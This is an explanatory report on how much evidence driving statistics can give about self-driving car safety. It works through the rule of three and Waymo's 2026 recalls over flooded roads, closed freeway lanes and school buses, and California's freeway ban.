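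A report of a near miss also doesn't show what caused it. Fremont and colleagues switched off shadows in their simulator, but nobody can do that on a street. In the UN talks, Japan has raised a related concern that when a single network does everything from perception to decisions in a car, investigators may struggle to reproduce an accident or find its root cause. A manufacturer that doesn't know the cause cannot add the right condition to the ODD and can only exclude the whole road or the whole afternoon.

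## Waymo's driverless cars on freeways and flooded roads

Waymo, a self-driving company owned by Alphabet, reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. In 2026 it twice took its cars off freeways across the country because they kept driving into lanes closed for construction. The crash rate is an average over every mile the cars drive, and closed lanes are one condition that makes up a tiny share of those miles.

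### What miles without a crash can prove

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of a fatal crash on every mile, and what happens on one mile does not affect the next. The chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that n clean miles leave plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

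For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

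That is the most favourable case, because it assumes no fatal crashes. One fatal crash raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. A company that wants to show its cars are better than human drivers needs to log far more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, it would take about 11 billion miles to have a good chance of proving it.

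Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA had made a similar argument about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The common requirement in aviation is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a test to show this would have to run three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one copy of the software or 34 years for 10,000 copies running at once.

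Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority's output. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, two would fail in the same hour only about three times in ten billion hours. But earlier experiments had found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and measuring how often two versions fail together would take about as long as testing the whole system directly.

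All of these calculations assume that p, and therefore the software, stays the same. Waymo updates its software regularly, and one update introduced a fault, which the company describes in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the US road safety agency NHTSA. Waymo's cars had long had features to stop them from blocking buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Afterwards, some cars that had stopped for a school bus wrongly registered that they were blocking it, and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Millions of miles of driving on the earlier software could not have revealed this fault, because it arose only when the old features interacted with the new predictions.

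### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The company also claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The distance is very close to Kalra and Paddock's minimum, so even with no deaths it would barely be enough to show that the cars are no deadlier than American drivers were in 2013. Injury crashes are much more common, so 270 million miles is enough to estimate their rate much more precisely. Suppose comparable human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo's cars had 180. Chance variation in a count of 180 is roughly 26 either way, which puts the reduction between 79% and 85%. Chance couldn't explain a reduction that large, so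 any serious doubt has to be about whether the comparison with human drivers is sound.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them at Waymo, describe the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They took Waymo's crashes from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and human crashes from police records in the same areas. They counted every crash, whoever caused it. They adjusted the human figures by giving more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most and adding an estimate of injury crashes not reported to the police.

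The second adjustment favours Waymo, but it accounts for only part of the reduction. If a third of human injury crashes go unreported, the adjustment multiplies the human rate by 1.5. Removing it would lower the reduction from 82% to 73%.

A harder objection is that the comparison group includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and people in old cars with poor brakes. Comparing Waymo with this group helps show what happens when it replaces average traffic, but not whether it is safer than a sober taxi driver in a new car. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024), a study from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, examined the effect of newer cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. The age of the cars therefore seems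 to explain little of the gap, although Waymo had only two injury claims in that period, and the study did not separate sober drivers from drunk ones.

Weather is also difficult to match. When Waymo suspends its service during a storm, its record includes no driving from that period, but people who have to get home still drive, and their crashes count in the human figures. A company can therefore improve its average without its cars getting any better at driving in storms. Suspending service gives riders good reason to feel safer, but the improved average is a poor guide to what happens when a storm arrives before the cars are off the road.

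None of this comes close to offsetting an 82% reduction. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on ordinary streets.

### How a rare failure disappears in an average

An average can be this good even if the cars are terrible in some particular condition. Set the human injury-crash rate at 1 and suppose, to keep things simple, that it is the same everywhere. Suppose one mile in 10,000 runs beside a closed lane, and that Waymo's cars crash there 100 times as often as people do. On all other miles their rate is 0.17. The overall rate is then

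0.9999 × 0.17 + 0.0001 × 100 = 0.18.

So Waymo would report a reduction of 82% instead of 83%. Ten of its 180 crashes would have happened in just 27,000 miles, over which human drivers would probably have had none. The 82% is a marginal result, and nobody could tell from it that Waymo's cars were a hundred times more dangerous than human drivers in this condition.

Failures that injure no one do not affect Waymo's injury record, and these include the closed-lane incidents in its November recall, from which Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

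The rate of this kind of failure is the number of closed lanes the cars entered divided by the number they came across. Waymo's June recall report on construction zones describes 13 cars entering them but does not give the number of zones the cars avoided. If the cars came across 1,300 zones, they failed at 1% of them. If they came across 130,000, they failed at 0.01%.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

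On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the water swept the car into a creek.

The car's sensors had worked. Waymo reported a defect in the software, which on faster roads might slow the car for a flooded lane without stopping it. Reluctance to stop is understandable, because most water on a road is shallow, and a car that stops in fast traffic for every large puddle will eventually be hit from behind. The runway monitors also had trouble with false alarms, but a landing aircraft does not have traffic close behind it.

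Waymo's first remedy narrowed the cars' operational design domain (ODD) without changing that behaviour. On the day of the incident, the company changed the "approved scope of operation" to exclude more of the times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles while it worked on a final remedy. NHTSA's reply, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), records that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and requires an amended report.

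This made sense as an emergency measure because Waymo could apply it to every car within hours. But it works only if someone knows where the floods will be before the cars get there. A month later, on 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush, and another empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road. AJC (2026), the city's newspaper, reported that a journalist's ride home that should have taken 20 minutes took two and a half hours because her car got stuck three times. Waymo told the paper that its flood measures were in place, and pointed to the "unpredicted and rapid nature" of the storm. The company paused service in five cities.

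Waymo's explanation is probably true, but it also shows the weakness of the remedy. The ODD now excluded roads that were likely to flood, and the company used forecasts and maps to determine which roads those were. When the forecast was wrong, the cars faced the same situation as on 20 April, with sensors that could detect water and software that might not stop the car.

### Closed lanes from April to June

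The freeway incidents began in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into pre-planned construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars did not recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had operational measures in place, including better awareness of closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and into an active construction zone. This time the report attributes the error to the software failing to recognise the zone, giving higher priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. It does not give the number of cars affected by each cause, although the two causes call for different repairs.

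Suppose, as a simplification, that the software gives each possible path a penalty and chooses the path with the lowest. Staying in a lane where traffic has suddenly slowed has a penalty of 10, and crossing a line of cones into a closed lane has a penalty of 8. The car will drive through the cones even if it recognises them all, so training it on more pictures of cones would not help. Raising the penalty for crossing cones to 20 would keep the car out. But it might also keep the car in its lane when a truck skids towards it and the closed lane is empty, so the developer cannot simply set the penalty very high.

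Waymo paused freeway driving again, decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles, and began updating their software on 16 June. The update addressed both causes. It improved recognition of construction zones, raised their priority over other hazards, and made the car slow down if it might already be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures and make more help available from remote staff. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. The report describes what the new software does, but not how Waymo tested it.

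### California's ban and the November recall

The problem came back in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The next day, highway patrol vehicles were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco when a Waymo car tried to get past them, briefly driving onto the shoulder. Potter describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down. Unlike a construction zone, this situation had no cones to recognise, and the patrol vehicles were moving.

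Also on 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the recall notice (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars drove into freeway lanes closed off with cones.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. In the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), a spokesman calls the driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars repeatedly entered zones where people were working. He told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the latest incidents came after the "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the incidents of 18 May. The DMV had approved an expanded ODD for Waymo less than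 a year earlier, on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, a filing with another state regulator.

The ban became public on 17 November. By then Waymo had also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Two days later it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be its whole driverless fleet.

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, for intersections where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

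Waymo attributes the closed-lane recall to unusual circumstances and told the press that the episodes were "largely isolated incidents". It describes recalls as standard steps in improving its technology and says its cars reduce crashes overall, which the evidence supports. The claim that the incidents were largely isolated is harder to accept, because the June and November recalls describe 24 cars entering closed lanes or construction zones in two states over seven months, with several cars often making the same mistake on the same day.

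Eleven entries without a collision are weak evidence of safety. They are too few for the rule of three to be accurate, but the exact calculation shows that the November incidents are compatible with a collision rate of up to 24% per entry. Even that limit is too low, because three cars that enter the same closure on the same night are not three independent trials.

At the end of November, Waymo's cars were still giving rides on city streets, but not on freeways. The company was still testing on freeways with trained specialists in the cars. Rivers reported on 30 November that the closed-lane recall still had no final fix, and the DMV had given no date for lifting its ban.

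### Four different failures

Some of these events are poorly described as cars leaving their ODD, and describing them all that way obscures what needs repairing.

| Failure | Example | What might repair it |
|---|---|---|
| A condition is missing from the ODD | The flood limits in force on 20 April allowed a car onto a road that flooded | A new limit, and a way to check it in time |
| The condition is present but the car does not recognise it | Ramp-closure signs in Phoenix | Better perception, or reliable data on closures |
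| The car recognises the condition but does not act on it | Flood water in San Antonio; stopped school buses | Different priorities in the software |
| The company wrongly believes it has fixed the problem | Construction zones after the June update | Better evidence before the cars return |

Adding conditions to the ODD helps only with the first failure. The opening section gave SAE International's example of a driving system restricted to freeways with no construction. If Waymo had written the same restriction, the cars in Phoenix would still have driven past the signs, because a car cannot follow that restriction if it does not recognise construction. The only limit that would certainly have worked is the one California imposed, which excludes the whole freeway. A map and a position sensor are enough to enforce it, but it also rules out every mile on which the cars were driving well.

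Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors and other runtime monitors are meant for the second failure but do not help with the third. In San Antonio, a warning about unfamiliar water would only have repeated information the software already had. Similarly, the school-bus recall involved cars that had stopped correctly before setting off again. These two cases show why detecting the boundary is not enough. UN Regulation No. 185 will require manufacturers to test situations in which a car has to begin a fallback response.

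One incident can also involve more than one failure. The San Antonio car should not have been on that road in that weather, and it should have stopped once it was there. Waymo's interim remedy addressed the first failure, and the Atlanta incident exposed the second.

The fourth failure kept recurring after Waymo tried to fix it. Waymo restricted freeway driving in April and introduced new measures, but seven cars entered a construction zone in May. It updated the software in June and again on 6 November, but cars entered closed lanes in October and on 9 November. The engineers may well have fixed the exact fault they found each time. A person would recognise both signs on a ramp in Phoenix and cones between two lanes near San Francisco as construction, but the two may have very little in common for the network.

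The school-bus recall had a similar sequel. Waymo reported that every affected car had the corrected software by 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the 2025 date. The National Transportation Safety Board says it is examining an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 and similar ones there. The later incidents do not prove that the update failed to correct the fault it was written for, because cars might pass school buses for several reasons. NHTSA wants to establish the causes, though the danger to a child crossing the road is the same whether the fault is old or new.

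### How many closed lanes would be enough?

California will lift its ban when Waymo "demonstrates to the Department that it has taken effective corrective actions", according to the Associated Press. The DMV has not published a numerical threshold for this, but the rule of three gives a rough estimate of one.

Suppose the old software entered one in every 1,000 closed lanes it encountered. To show with 95% confidence that new software does better, Waymo would need about 3,000 closed lanes in a row without an entry. If the old rate was one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000. Both numbers are far smaller than 275 million miles because the test includes only encounters with closed lanes. A fleet of test cars could collect several thousand in a reasonable time, with specialists on board to keep road workers safe. Waymo would have to count every time a specialist had to take over as a failure.

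The 3,000 closures would have to resemble those the cars will encounter later. Passing the same cones on Route 101 every night for a year would be close to repeating a single trial. Ramp signs, cones and moving police vehicles would probably each need a separate count, since success with one has not meant success with another. Simulation could supply more examples, including some too dangerous to stage, but someone would have to show that the network responds to simulated cones as it does to real ones.

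Waymo would also have to keep the software unchanged while it counted successes. If a car entered a closed lane after 2,500 successes and the engineers corrected the fault, the corrected software would be a new version. The earlier successes would count towards that version only if the correction had not made anything else worse, as the update that introduced the school-bus fault did.
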